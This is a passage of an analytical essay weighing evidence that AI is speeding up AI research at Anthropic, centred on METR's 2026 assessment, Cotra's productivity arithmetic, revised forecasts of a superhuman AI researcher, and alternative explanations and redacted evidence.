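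In September 2026 Naam argued that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each gain in AI now produces further gains only 10% to 20% as large. At 20%, the further gains shrink toward zero, and the total, including the original gain, comes to 1.25 times the original. Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement, from tools that make researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first type and on the second, in which strong models train smaller ones. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, but with diminishing returns unless somebody makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

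Forethought and Naam disagree partly because they rely on different evidence. Forethought asks what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, and uses decades of efficiency data. Naam gives more weight to how often current systems need help. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached 80% success only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. This is good evidence that AI research still needs people, but weaker evidence about what λ and β would be once AI does all of it.

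### What Anthropic's own figures imply

Models of this kind, such as the one Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in METR's *Notes* in July 2026, need data on how much AI already contributes to research. For most of 2026, the main data were the companies' own counts.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive under all the standard economic models he tried. In the simplest model, output rises by a factor of 8^s, where s is the share of research work that consists of coding, so output doubles if s is one third and rises 2.8-fold if s is one half. Others at METR disagree with this argument, which assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. According to METR's *Notes*, project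 maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. This objection applies less to Anthropic's figure, which counts only merged code.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. The share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August, but no area had reached AL5.

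On the logit scale this is a gain of at least 3.5 units in six months, faster than the rise on ARC-AGI-2 during 2025. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also collaborated on most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks it led had never delayed anyone.

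### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic showed them figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and headcount, as well as test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

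The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR put the index's growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years of earlier progress in one year. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, whose training finished between July and October.

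| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Haiku 5.5 document, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

The 95% interval reflects only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable choices lower the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. METR's overall judgement is firmer than these estimates alone would support because it also draws on evidence Anthropic would not let it publish. Most but not all of the staff on the project shared this judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks. METR was less sure what the speed-up means for broader work.

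METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far, but METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

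Staff also gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, The Indian Express reports. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own earlier research, it added, had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

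METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress within 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more detail. The finding matters for the last row of the table of doublings, because a severe shortage of chips for experiments would weaken the loop.

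Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In an August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up the work, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed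 the company's early warning threshold.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and only the algorithms are improving faster than before. If each normally contributes half of all progress, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

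Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore be 4 to 9 times more productive for algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times faster.

Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months AI would need to speed researchers up about tenfold, but stresses that the true figure could be well above or below that. It would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day, which Cotra considers far more valuable than ten times as many staff.

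The answer is very sensitive to its inputs. The next table repeats the first two steps for METR's central estimate and both ends of its range, with all of the speed-up attributed to AI and half of normal progress to algorithms.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithms | Labour productivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

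The square root matters as much. For a doubled pace, the 9 in the middle row becomes 5 if labour has twice the weight of experiments, and 27 if it has half the weight. Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The match adds only a little support, since almost any answer from 3 to 25 would have fit the arithmetic and METR puts hardly any weight on the polls.

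Cotra expects the gains to compound, because more capable AI would speed up the researchers further. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In the model, this requires either that λ exceeds β or that AI still has many research tasks left to take over. METR's data bear more on the second condition. Nearly three quarters of Anthropic's research was still below AL4 in August, which left plenty to automate, so a further speed-up in 2027 is plausible even if the loop would fade later.

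### Forecasts revised on the same report

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research that year. Five days after METR's report, the group brought its forecasts sharply forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's figures imply about the same speedup, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

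Their main forecast is for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. As recently as February, a simple model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032.

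The group reached its dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Its full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in "research taste", extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's effect on research per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
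| Staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on the same few inputs: METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own work, and guesses by Anthropic's staff. If Anthropic's progress has in fact sped up by 1.3 times, several of the dates would move back together.

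Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate therefore means forecasting from a small and unusual set, and it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. If METR's findings were five times more likely when the true figure is at least 1.7 than when it is lower, a prior chance of 4% would rise only to 17%. If they were twenty times more likely, it would rise to 45%. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong somewhere and look for the error, but they reach no strong conclusions. When they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the model's forecast moves later.

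According to Zvi, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR reported, whereas Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones. The economic models of weak links give reason to doubt that, and so do the agents that abandoned their most ambitious research aims on the first day.

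### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may have been catching up, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already proved. On Anthropic's own index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was 9 points behind OpenAI's o3, released that April. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like acceleration.

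The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when rivals' models are included, which fits this explanation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two readings of the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the acceleration a baseline error. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, so the index understates how good its models are. These readings have opposite implications, and the scores alone can't show which is right. Catching up also can't explain gains a company makes after taking the lead.

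OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also rely heavily on AI agents. The record on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 15 points a year up to GPT-5 and by about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. If AI had doubled the pace of research throughout the industry, the second figure should have been close to 30. OpenAI, like Anthropic, may have had stronger models that it did not release, but Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate for that company only from 1.7 to 1.9. More likely, the speedup is particular to Anthropic or is smaller than METR thinks.

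One model, Claude Mythos Preview, may also account for a good part of the rise. Anthropic put its trend before that model at about 13.6 points a year, and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend. A year at 1.9 times the old pace would add about 12 points beyond the trend, so Mythos Preview accounts for nearly half of the extra points. The rest come from later, unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

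More staff or more chips for experiments could also have contributed, since either would speed up research without any help from AI. METR lists such factors among the reasons its estimate of acceleration may be too high, and its confidence about compute concerns only the growth of training compute. METR saw data on headcount and experiments, so it presumably took them into account when it arrived at 80%. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, as Cotra notes, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

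The public evidence could also understate the acceleration. Some growth rates inside Anthropic had risen again shortly before METR finished, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. If the redacted evidence is stronger, as METR's wording suggests, readers who look only at the index will underestimate the acceleration.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

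Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which findings depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so access alone would not have been enough to reach a firm conclusion.

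Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks.

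The main reason for caution is that only one team, at one company, has examined the data, and only a few new models appeared in the period it covers. Anthropic also had a possible motive to report rapid progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, but it had played down the acceleration in its August report.

Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, separately from this assessment, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems comparable to what its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without prior approval and that Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. If those details include the algorithms behind the speed-up, the estimate of AI's share will remain hard to verify.
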